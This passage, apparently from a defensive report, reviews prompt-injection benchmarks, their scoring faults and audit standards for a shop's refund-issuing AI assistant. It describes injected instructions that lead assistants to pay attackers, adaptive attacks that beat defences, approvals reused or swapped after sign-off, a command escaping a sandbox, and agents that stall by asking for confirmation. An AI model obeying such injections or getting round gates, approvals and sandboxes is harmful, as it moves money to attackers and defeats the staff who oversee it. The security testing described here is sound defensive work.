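| Utility without attacks | Share of ordinary tickets it resolves correctly | An assistant with no controls may score best |
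| Utility under attack | Share of hostile tickets on which it still completes the staff member's task | The attacker may have been paid too |
| False denial rate | Share of valid refund requests that the gate or sandbox refuses | It leaves out requests the model should have made but didn't |
| Behaviour after a failure | Whether refunds stop when the policy file is missing | A system can fail safely and still be easy to attack when it works |

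*SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injections, notes that the same run can count towards both utility and attack success. The assistant could, for example, send the right email about the late parcel and also pay the stranger £900.

### How AgentDojo works

Many of the published results for Progent, FIDES, CaMeL and Twin Agent come from AgentDojo, a benchmark built by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), two of whom later worked on CaMeL. The benchmark simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, each with its own data, such as emails or transactions, and tools that read or change the data.

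The original version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment produces 629 security cases. A later version, 1.2.1, has 949. A typical case in the bank works like this:

1. The test program puts the attacker's instruction in a file that the assistant has to read.
2. The user asks the assistant to pay the bill in that file, and the assistant calls tools until it finishes.
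3. Ordinary code inspects the accounts. One function checks whether the assistant paid the bill, and another checks whether the attacker's goal was met.

Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over a language model for the last step because a judge that reads the attack might follow it too.

The benchmark's 2024 results are a poor guide to current models, but one is still useful to the shop. In a defence called the tool filter, the model picks the tools it will need before it reads any untrusted text. This cut attack success to 7.5%, largely because many tasks only require reading, while the attacker's goal requires sending or paying. But in 17% of the cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack, so the filter couldn't help. The shop has this problem whenever it handles a refund, because the honest customer and the attacker both need the refund tool.

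### What AgentDojo leaves out

AgentDojo includes a standard attack, a message telling the assistant to do the attacker's task first. Small changes to the wording greatly affect how often the attack succeeds. In one comparison, it succeeded 45.8% of the time when it referred to "the user" and 23.2% when it used the wrong name. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add attacks that adapt. Many later evaluations have still used the standard attack.

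Most of the tasks are also predictable, so they suit a system that plans first. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only 6 of the 97 tasks as requiring the assistant to change its plan along the way. The FIDES team's percentages imply about 20, probably because the two teams used different definitions.

AgentDojo also tests one task at a time. *Bad Memory* (2026) points out that the benchmark has no method for testing attacks that persist between sessions, such as a hostile instruction that an assistant saves in its notes and reads in a later session. AgentDojo measures only utility without attacks, utility under attack, and attack success, so it can't show whether a log is accurate or what happens when a component fails.

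### Scoring faults in the early benchmarks

InjecAgent, also from 2024, is a simpler test that gives a model one tool result containing an attack and checks what the model does next. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) summarizes InjecAgent's best-known result, which is that attacks on an agent using GPT-4 succeeded 24% of the time, or 47% with an extra passage urging the model to comply.

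Such attacks quickly become less effective as models improve. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) ran InjecAgent on the newer GPT-4o in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. The basic attack succeeded 8.3% of the time and the "enhanced" one only 3.8%, probably because the extra passage made the attack more obvious. InjecAgent also does not measure utility, so a defence that disabled the assistant would get a perfect score.

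Agent Security Bench has a more serious fault. It counts an attack as successful if the assistant calls one of the attacker's tools, but it adds those tools to the assistant's selection even when the assistant didn't choose them. Bhagwatkar and colleagues removed this step and let the assistant choose from the full set, which still included the attacker's tools. Attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. Progent reduced attack success on the same benchmark from 70.3% to 3.9%, but much of that 70.3% may have come from the benchmark and not from any weakness that an attacker could use.

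They found faults in AgentDojo as well. In some cases the attack text replaces the amounts on a bill, so no assistant could pay it correctly. In another, the assistant fails the task if it sends the right message plus one extra. Fixing these problems raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2% with no change to the assistant.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tested their own defence, in which a language model rewrites each tool result to remove instructions. It reduced the success rate of the standard attack on AgentDojo to zero, which they describe as "perfect security". But when they tried deceptive wording and then an attacker that learned from its failures, 30% of attacks in the Slack environment succeeded. As with the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, stopping the standard attack was weak evidence that the defence would stop stronger ones.

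### Newer benchmarks in 2026

AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Each task requires a change of plan and includes a helpful instruction in outside text, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first, so a defence can't succeed by ignoring all outside instructions. The table shows some of Li and colleagues' results with GPT-4o.

| Defence | Utility without attacks | Attack success |
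|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, which plans first and checks later changes to the plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL scored perfectly on security but completed no tasks, so the score means little here. Progent's errors in assigning permissions accumulated over long tasks, so by the later stages it blocked nearly all the useful tools.

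Planning first could still suit the shop despite these results, because AgentDyn consists entirely of tasks that are hard for such designs, while most of the shop's tickets are routine. Three of AgentDyn's authors also worked on DRIFT, the best performer among the designs that limit what the assistant can do. The tests used AgentDojo's standard attack, which Li and colleagues accept is weak against the newest models. *AutoDojo* (2026) addresses that weakness by running adaptive attacks on tasks from both benchmarks.

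Li and colleagues also had to tell the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, because the agents often stopped to ask and never finished. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. No attacks succeeded with AgentDojo's default instructions, but the run records showed that the model often put off payments when the request was vague. An assistant that stops to ask looks secure in a test where nobody answers, but in the shop, Aisha might say yes. Testers should therefore count requests for confirmation separately from successes and refusals.

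### A replication of Progent

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the Progent study with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which both acted as the assistant and wrote the policies. They ran three of AgentDojo's environments three times each.

Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. The team then attacked the model that updates the policy, with injected text that presented the harmful action as a routine, already authorized step. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The low rate is encouraging, but it could reflect a weak attack, because the softer wording may have been less effective on the assistant.

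Utility fell much more in this test than in the original study, which found little change. Utility under attack dropped from 45.2% to 27.1%, and Progent made about 15 times as many model calls per task. A small model is probably worse at writing policies.

In the office environment, no attacks succeeded even without Progent. The team checked a typical run and found that the assistant had received the attack and ignored it because the user had only asked for a summary. So a third of the average came from an environment where the defence had no successful attacks to prevent. The team works for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this kind of design, and the study has not been peer reviewed.

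### Jing's test of a complete system

Most of these benchmarks test whether hostile text can mislead an assistant. In a September 2026 preprint, Jing, an independent researcher, instead assumes that the agent is already hostile or under an attacker's control, and tests the gate, executor, approvals, sandbox and log meant to constrain it. Jing wrote 313 cases for an agent that runs commands on a Windows computer, and finalized them before testing any version of the system.

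| Group | Cases |
|---|---|
| Normal work | 54 |
| Openly dangerous commands | 74 |
| Dangerous commands in disguise | 122 |
| Changed, forged or reused approvals | 31 |
| Broken components, such as a missing policy file | 32 |

Jing compared eight versions of the system, mainly by effective attack success, which is the share of disguised commands that the system permits. This measure excludes five of the 122 commands because they couldn't run on any computer, so blocking them doesn't count in the gate's favor.

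| Version | Permitted, of 117 | Effective attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, with no gate | 115 | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the command's text | 51 | 43.6% |
| Full architecture | 36 | 30.8% |
| Full architecture, plus a check that approved files haven't changed | 36 | 30.8% |
| The same, plus an operating-system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

Another version accepted only structured requests, like the shop's tool calls. It permitted 4 of 18 (22.2%), but the sample is too small and too different from the others to rank this version against them.

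The sandbox did better than the gate because it doesn't have to interpret a disguised command. Only the last two steps in the table add a single control, so only those steps show which control caused the change. The file check, which was meant to stop approval attacks, raised the share of them that the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%, but it made no difference against disguised commands.

The sandbox also denied 11 of 54 normal tasks (20.4%), but five of these only read files, and Jing's simulation had misclassified them as writes. The corrected false denial rate is 6 of 54, or 11.1%. The gate made no false denials. The six remaining denials occurred mainly because the gate allowed work in places where the sandbox did not, a mismatch that an operator could fix.

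### Why the headline figures need care

Jing also tested whether a model could replace the gate. Jing instructed three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each model judge each of 150 cases five times. The table uses each model's majority verdict.

| System | Disguised commands permitted | Normal tasks not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 of 59 (89.8%) | 1 of 30 (3.3%) |
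| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56 of 59 (94.9%) | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59 of 59 (100%) | 0 of 30 |
| Full architecture with file check and sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

These figures count a request for confirmation as an executed action. That is reasonable if the agent approves its own requests, but it overstates the models' failures if a person answers them. Astra's 100% includes commands for which it asked for confirmation, as it did in 32.7% of all its calls, including those about normal work. The same rule makes the models look better on normal work. DeepSeek asked for confirmation in 62.7% of its calls about normal tasks, which would be tiresome for staff, but the table shows every normal task as completed.

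The samples also differ, since the models judged 59 disguised commands and 30 normal tasks, while the system was tested on 117 commands and 54 tasks. Jing calls the comparison directional, and the gap between 7.7% and about 90% is probably too wide for the samples alone to explain. It is unclear how much of the gap would remain if a person answered the requests for confirmation.

The 7.7% figure comes from a behavioural model, software that predicts what the sandbox would do. To check it, Jing ran 94 of the disguised commands in the real sandbox. Only 66 gave a usable result, because the others couldn't run in the test copy, had no effect, or never got past the agent. Five of the 66 (7.6%) took effect.

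The behavioural model predicted that five of the 94 commands would take effect, but none of them was among the five that did. On the 66 usable cases alone, it predicted a rate of 3.0%. The close match between 7.7% and 7.6% is therefore largely a coincidence, and the simulation is a poor guide to which commands are dangerous.

The five real failures were also less alarming than the rate suggests. Three deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, and stray files from the agent made the result of a fourth unclear. In the fifth, the command escaped the sandbox and deleted a decoy file outside the permitted area without any warning. The behavioural model had missed this possibility because it was built on the assumption that a sandbox that blocks writes to a location also blocks deletions there.

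### Defects that appeared only when the system ran

Jing found four defects in the system by running the benchmark, and none by reviewing the design. One was the loss of log records when several programs write at once. Two concerned approvals:

- **Changed files.** An early version tied each approval to the description of the action but not to the file that would run, so an agent could swap the file after approval. In tests with a decoy, two of seven such attacks deleted it. After Jing tied approvals to the exact contents of the file, none of the seven ran.
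- **Reused approvals.** A later version let an agent use an approval again. The system blocked only 77.8% of these attempts until Jing made each approval work once, which raised the figure to 100%.

The reused approval was hard to notice because the log showed an ordinary, valid verdict. To detect this, someone had to use the same approval twice and see whether the second action went through.

The fourth defect made the system look safer than it was to anyone who looked only at the number of blocked requests. A programming error caused two kinds of legitimate request to fail every time, and the gate recorded each failure as a denial.

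The tests had faults as well. After a software update, one of the deliberate breakages stopped taking effect, so the share of cases in which the system failed closed (refused requests when something was broken) appeared to drop from 87.5% to 81.2%. The system's behaviour had not changed, and the figure returned to 87.5% once Jing repaired the test. The system still did not fail closed in one case in eight, and an operator should investigate those cases.

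### What 9 successes in 117 can show

If Jing had written a different set of 117 disguised commands, the system might have permitted 6 or 14 of them. A confidence interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from the measured one.

Suppose the true rate is p. In repeated samples of 117, the measured rate would vary around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/117), and about 95% of the time it would fall within 1.96 standard deviations. The Wilson interval, which Jing uses, contains every p for which the result we got would fall within that range:

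|9/117 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/117).

Solving this gives a range of 4.1% to 14.0%. The same method gives 5.2% to 22.2% for the 6 false denials in 54 normal cases. The shop could therefore be wrongly refusing anywhere from about one legitimate request in 20 to more than one in five, and it would need to test more normal cases to narrow the range.

A result of zero also leaves room for doubt. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)^100. Setting this equal to 5% gives

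p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

A system that lets through 3% of attacks would block every attack in a 100-trial test about one time in 20. If no attacks succeed in n trials, that rules out success rates above roughly 3/n. The shop would need about 300 trials with no successful attacks to rule out a 1% rate, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%.

These calculations account only for chance in which cases were chosen. They assume that the cases are independent and typical of what attackers will try, which is rarely true of test cases. Jing's disguised commands belong to 15 families, so a gap that lets one through may let through others in the same family. AgentDojo's 629 cases reuse 27 goals and, in many studies, one form of attack, so zero successes on them is weaker evidence than the calculated upper limit of 0.5% suggests. Similarly, running one ticket 100 times shows how much the model varies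 on that ticket only.

### A test protocol for the shop

The shop can combine the best features of these studies in eight steps.

1. **Write the policy and the cases first.** Each case should state the correct decision. The ordinary tickets should come from real work, with names and account numbers replaced. The shop can add attacks to the same tickets, much as *MetaPI* (2026) builds injection benchmarks from ordinary agent benchmarks.
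2. **Use a copy with decoys.** A fake payment service should accept refunds and record them without moving money. The copy needs to be properly separate. In one of Jing's runs without the sandbox, two commands reached the live system and deleted a protected file, which Jing noticed and restored only because a check ran after every case.
3. **Check that each attack can work.** *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo can run the attacker's goals as ordinary requests, to see whether the assistant is capable of them. Jing cites a 2026 replication by Khan, AlKhanbashi and Mohamed that likewise urges testers to report whether the goal was feasible. If the assistant can't issue a £900 refund when staff ask for one, a failed attack is no credit to the gate.
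4. **Let the attackers adapt.** They should know the policy, see each denial and try again. Narisetty and colleagues recommend that they also target the person who approves requests and any labels that mark text as trusted. Some attacks should use only permitted actions, such as twenty refunds of £45. Others should go straight to the gate as tool calls, as in Fokou's test of Parallax.
5. **Repeat every run that involves a model.** Jing set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, and they still gave the same verdict all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases. The shop should report how many hostile tickets ever succeeded as well as the average.
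6. **Remove one control at a time.** The same cases should run with and without the control.
7. **Break each component.** Testers should delete the policy file, fill the log's disk, stop the gate halfway through a request and leave approvals unanswered. They should also use a log of realistic size. With 50,000 lines in Jing's log, looking up a recent approval took 164 milliseconds, until a redesign cut it to less than one. The shop would reach 50,000 lines in two and a half days.
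8. **Compare the log with the effects.** The shop can reconcile the log with the fake payment service's records, as it does every night with the real ones. Here it can also look for missing denials, because the testers have their own list of the requests they sent straight to the gate. Any mismatch needs an explanation before the assistant handles real money, even if every attack failed.

Jing's sandbox test shows how much the sixth step can establish. Jing ran 88 commands both with and without the sandbox. Removing it changed 45 of them from refused to executed, and none changed the other way. If the sandbox made no difference, each of those 45 changes would have been equally likely to go in either direction, and the chance of all 45 going the same way would be

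2 × 0.5^45 ≈ 6 × 10^−14.

Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation, even with only 88 commands. A shop that used one set of tickets with the gate and a different set without it would need far more tickets to reach the same confidence.

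## What do standards, regulators and auditors look for in a deployed application?

A payment provider, an insurer or a regulator will probably want to judge the assistant against requirements that the shop didn't write, even if the shop is satisfied with its own tests. Several published documents contain such requirements, but most have no legal force and few are specific about gates and logs.

### Guidance, requirements, certification and law

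Guidance is advice that a company can ignore without penalty. The most relevant example is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the agency published in May 2026 with its counterparts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand. Some of its recommendations are precise enough to test, but others, such as "upskill the organisation to build AI literacy", offer no obvious way to tell whether a company has met them.

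Version 1.0 of OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* contains 191 requirements that a tester can mark as met or not met. They are divided into three levels. Level 1 is for every AI application. OWASP recommends Level 2 for systems that process personal data, which includes the shop's assistant. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other high-value targets. The standard is voluntary, but a buyer can write its requirements into a contract.

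The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a broader catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53. Federal agencies have to apply it to their own systems, but it is voluntary for a shop.

An outside body can examine a company and certify that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), the standard requires a documented AI policy and whichever operational controls the company selects. Two certified companies can therefore have very different controls, and a buyer can't infer from the certificate that, for example, a gate checks each refund.

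The EU's AI Act is legally binding, but its logging duties cover only the systems it classifies as high-risk.

Some of the most specific text about agents is still in draft. AIMS, a draft on agent identity, comes from an IETF working group, so it has more backing than Sharif's logging format. It can still change, and in April 2026 its security considerations section read "TODO Security" (*AI Identity*, 2026).

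### What the documents require of the gate and the log

| Document | Force | Permission to act | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-country guidance | Advice | Check every request at runtime, using "a centralised policy decision point"; system designers or operators decide when a person must approve | Keep agents in areas "with no write access to logs"; hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it |
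| OWASP's standard | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | Authorization at runtime; human approval for high-impact actions (chapter 9) | Log interactions "with session context" (12.1.1); for certain actions, record the approver, time, parameters and outcome (12.4.2) |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Mandatory for US federal systems | Identify the duties that different people should hold, and set access rights to match (AC-5) | Protect logs and logging tools from unauthorized access, change and deletion, and alert someone if it happens (AU-9) |
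| AIMS | Draft | A user's confirmation is not sufficient authorization by itself | Audit records must be tamper-evident |
| EU AI Act | Law, for high-risk systems | People must be able to oversee the system effectively (Article 14) | Automatic recording of events (Article 12); retention for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) |

The five-country guidance comes closest to the shop's situation. In one scenario, an organization uses an agent to sort support tickets and look up accounts, then adds another company's scheduling component without reviewing its permissions. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent relies on permission decisions it stored at start-up, the attacker can use account functions that should need a fresh check, and then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. The shop's gate would make this harder because it checks each refund when it is requested.

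Other parts of the guidance fit the shop less well. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A £30 refund under a daily limit arguably qualifies, but an unlimited refund tool wouldn't. They also suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high. Approval by several agents is weak protection if they all read the same hostile ticket. Following the advice to monitor prompts and internal reasoning means collecting a lot of personal data, so the shop would need separate access rules for its model traces.

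Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* says that Chapter 9 of OWASP's standard, on agents, covers topics including tool isolation, spending and loop limits, kill switches and authorization at runtime. Beard also describes a cryptographic link between an agent's identity and its actions, which would make it harder to forge a record of who did what. *付録 D* ("Appendix D"), an unofficial Japanese translation of a pre-release copy from March 2026, listed a control very similar to the shop's gate, which required the application to enforce its policy in a way that model output cannot bypass.

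OWASP warns that requirement numbers may change between versions. A contract should therefore include the version, as in v1.0-C9.4.3, which requires credentials for agents to "rotate on a defined schedule". Without the version, "C9.4.3" refers to the requirement with that number in the latest version.

Logging requirement 12.4.2 covers "security-critical proactive actions", so an assessor would also have to decide whether a refund is "proactive" when a member of staff asked the assistant to deal with the ticket. The shop should record the refund's details either way, because it needs them to investigate disputes.

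NIST wrote AC-5 for people, so applying it to an agent takes some judgment. The natural reading is that the assistant may propose the £60 refund but Aisha must approve it. AU-9 applies to any log without adaptation. Its optional additions include techniques described earlier, such as storing logs on a separate system (AU-9(2)) and protecting them cryptographically (AU-9(3)). NIST selects those two by default only for federal systems where a failure would have a high impact, so a system could satisfy the basic control without a hash chain.

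NIST's work specifically on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on identifying and authorizing software and AI agents. One of its questions is how to connect an agent's actions to a person's authorization. The center published the paper to collect comments, and it sets no requirements. Two other NIST documents, AI 300-1 and AI 200-2, were still initial drafts in September, according to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026).

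A log can meet a standard's minimum requirements and still be of little use. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* found that the seven audit fields AIMS requires include the requested action but omit arguments such as the recipient. The shop could fill in all seven fields and record "issue refund" without the £900 or the stranger's account. A separate OWASP list of risks for agents calls for logging those arguments.

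### Which systems the EU's logging duties cover

Article 12(1) of the AI Act requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Under Article 12(2), the logs must help people identify risky situations and substantial changes to the system, and must support monitoring once the system is in use.

Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer each to keep whichever of these logs it controls. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while the deployer uses it in its work. Each must keep its logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A company that builds a system for its own use can have both sets of duties.

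An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons, and the date the duties start to apply depends on which one.

| Reason a system is high-risk | Example | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Its use is on the Act's list of sensitive uses | Screening job applicants or assessing whether someone can repay a loan | 2 December 2027 |
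| It is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment under EU product law | Software in certain medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Issuing refunds is not on the list, so the shop's assistant would probably not be high-risk. That could change if the shop let customers pay in instalments and used the assistant to judge their creditworthiness. The shop charges in pounds, but the Act can also apply to companies outside the EU when people use a system's output in the EU.

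If the assistant became high-risk, the shop might need to change its retention plan. Keeping decision records for a year exceeds the minimum, but deleting most model traces after three months might not be acceptable if those traces are among the logs the Act requires.

The Act requires traceability but doesn't prescribe a gate or a hash chain. A provider could meet Article 12 with an ordinary log file if it recorded the right events. *Agentic process evidence* also stresses that keeping a log doesn't fulfil the separate duty under Article 14 to design the system so that people can oversee it while it runs. A gate that refers large refunds to staff could help with that duty, as could a live display and a stop button. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, which may lead some providers to build a gate even though the article doesn't mention one.

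### Do audits reward documents over working controls?

Critics of audits often argue that a company can pass by writing good policies, and some assessment criteria give them reason to worry. For one access-control requirement on AI systems, HITRUST, which runs a certification scheme, tells assessors to check that a policy exists, written or unwritten. A company could meet this criterion with its access controls switched off, though it is only one part of the assessment.

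Beard similarly argues that governance documents alone don't prove that controls work. He works for LRQA, which sells security testing, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound. A company can have a policy that no refund goes to a new account without approval even if the code contains no such rule.

Testing can miss the same problem if it doesn't check whether the application enforces its limits. SC Media's *What AI validation actually tests* describes an agent that gave classified files to people who weren't allowed to read them. The agent had passed a vulnerability scan that included prompt injection tests, but nobody had checked whether the retrieval system enforced its limits against queries worded to get around them. The shop would make the equivalent mistake if it tested whether the model resists hidden text but never tested whether the gate refuses £900.

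Assessors still need documents. An assessor who sees the gate deny a £55 refund can't tell whether that is correct without the shop's written policy. Documents also show who is responsible for reading the alerts. The better response to the objection is to treat each document as a claim and test it.

Some audit methods already check whether controls work as well as how they are designed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tell auditors to examine supporting tests of function, performance and security, as well as plans and policies. In SOC 2, a common type of report on a supplier's controls, a Type 1 report covers the design of controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. A buyer who wants evidence that controls work should ask for a Type 2 report and check that it covers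 the assistant.

### An assessment of the refund assistant

An assessor could test the shop's main claims in six steps. Steps 3 and 4 should use a copy of the system with a fake payment service, after the assessor has confirmed that the copy runs the same code and policy as the live system.

| Step | Evidence for a pass | Evidence for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace every route to the refund service | The payment service's own settings show that the assistant can reach it only through the executor | Another key or program that the assistant can use, such as the bulk refund script |
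| 2. Inspect who holds credentials | Only the executor's account can read the payment key, and the key permits nothing except refunds | The key appears in the ticket-reading process, a prompt, a log or shared code |
| 3. Submit forbidden and permitted requests | The gate denies the forbidden ones under the right rule; the permitted ones produce one correct payment each | Any forbidden payment, or a valid refund that the gate refuses |
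| 4. Disable the policy service | No payment goes out, and staff receive an alert | A payment goes out, or the host uses an old decision |
| 5. Try to alter the log with the agent's permissions | The operating system refuses every attempt to add, edit or delete a record | Any attempt succeeds |
| 6. Match a sample of refunds to decision records | Each refund has an earlier decision with the same amount and account, plus an approver if the policy requires one | A refund with no decision, or with different details |

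For the first step, the assessor should start at the payment service and work backwards, because the service can list every active key and the refunds issued with each. Starting with the assistant's code would reveal only the routes its developers remembered. Some refunds may legitimately bypass the gate, for example when managers issue them by hand on the payment service's website. In that case, the assessor should check that the assistant can't use a manager's account.

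In the second step, a failed attempt to read the key is stronger evidence than a screenshot of the permissions page. The assessor can sign in under the account that runs the ticket-reading process and try to open the file or secret store that contains the key. Searching old versions of the code also helps, because a key deleted from the current version remains in the history. If the key is there, the shop should replace it.

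The third step needs both kinds of request, because a broken gate that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of attacks. The assessor should send the £900 request both directly to the gate and through a hostile ticket. The test set should also include a run of £45 refunds to check the running total. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* sets a useful standard of evidence for refunds that need approval. The approval must have covered the exact action and its arguments, and must have been valid when the action ran, though evidence of this still can't show what Aisha understood when she approved.

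When the assessor stops the policy service in the fourth step, a valid £30 refund should wait or fail. The test should continue after the service restarts, because a queued request might then go out twice. The test should also include a request identical to one the gate allowed a minute earlier, because that request is the most likely to succeed if the host stores old decisions.

The fifth step tests the five-country recommendation that agents have no write access to logs. The assessor tries to edit a record with the permissions of the process that reads tickets, not an administrator's. If the edit succeeds, the shop fails this step, even if the log is tamper-evident and a hash chain later reveals the change. A separate test can cover a more powerful insider. The assessor edits a copy of the log as an administrator, recomputes the chain, and checks whether the result conflicts with the hash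 that the shop's accountant holds. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* concludes that even a successful check doesn't prove that a log is "tamper-proof", only that it matches what another party kept.

For the sixth step, the assessor should take the sample from the payment service's list, because a sample from the shop's log could not include a refund that the log had missed.

Sample size matters too. Suppose that 1% of refunds bypass the gate. The chance that a random sample of 60 contains at least one of them is

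1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 0.45, or about 45%.

A sample of 300 raises this to about 95%. At 212 refunds a day, the shop issues about 19,000 in three months. The assessor could use software to match them all in seconds and keep the sample for questions that need a person, such as whether the order supported the refund.

If any step fails, the shop should correct its claim or its system before anyone relies on it, even if the shop has lost no money. The shop should also repeat the relevant steps whenever someone adds a tool or a payment key, because an earlier pass may no longer hold. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines likewise call for new assessments after significant changes.

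### How many applications would pass?

There is little evidence on how many deployed applications would pass such an assessment. The available studies are small or rely on published documentation, and they cover only some of the assessment's steps.

The most direct evidence comes from the four open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues attacked. Three would fail the fifth step because the researchers could tamper with their logs. Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments that met all their conditions for accountability. However, that finding depends on what organizations and researchers chose to publish, and a company with a weak gate has little reason to describe it.

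Neither result gives a failure rate for companies in general. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. A tool isn't a deployed application, but the count suggests how little of the field a study of four agents can cover. Private systems might be better, because companies have money at stake, or worse, because outsiders can't inspect them.

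The newest standards are unlikely to settle the question soon. OWASP (2026) announced an Agent Control Standard only in September, and version 1.0 of its verification standard is also from this year. Even when companies begin to report compliance, the figures will probably come from those that volunteered for an assessment. A buyer choosing a support assistant today would learn more by asking the supplier for the results of the six steps, including any failures and how it responded to them.
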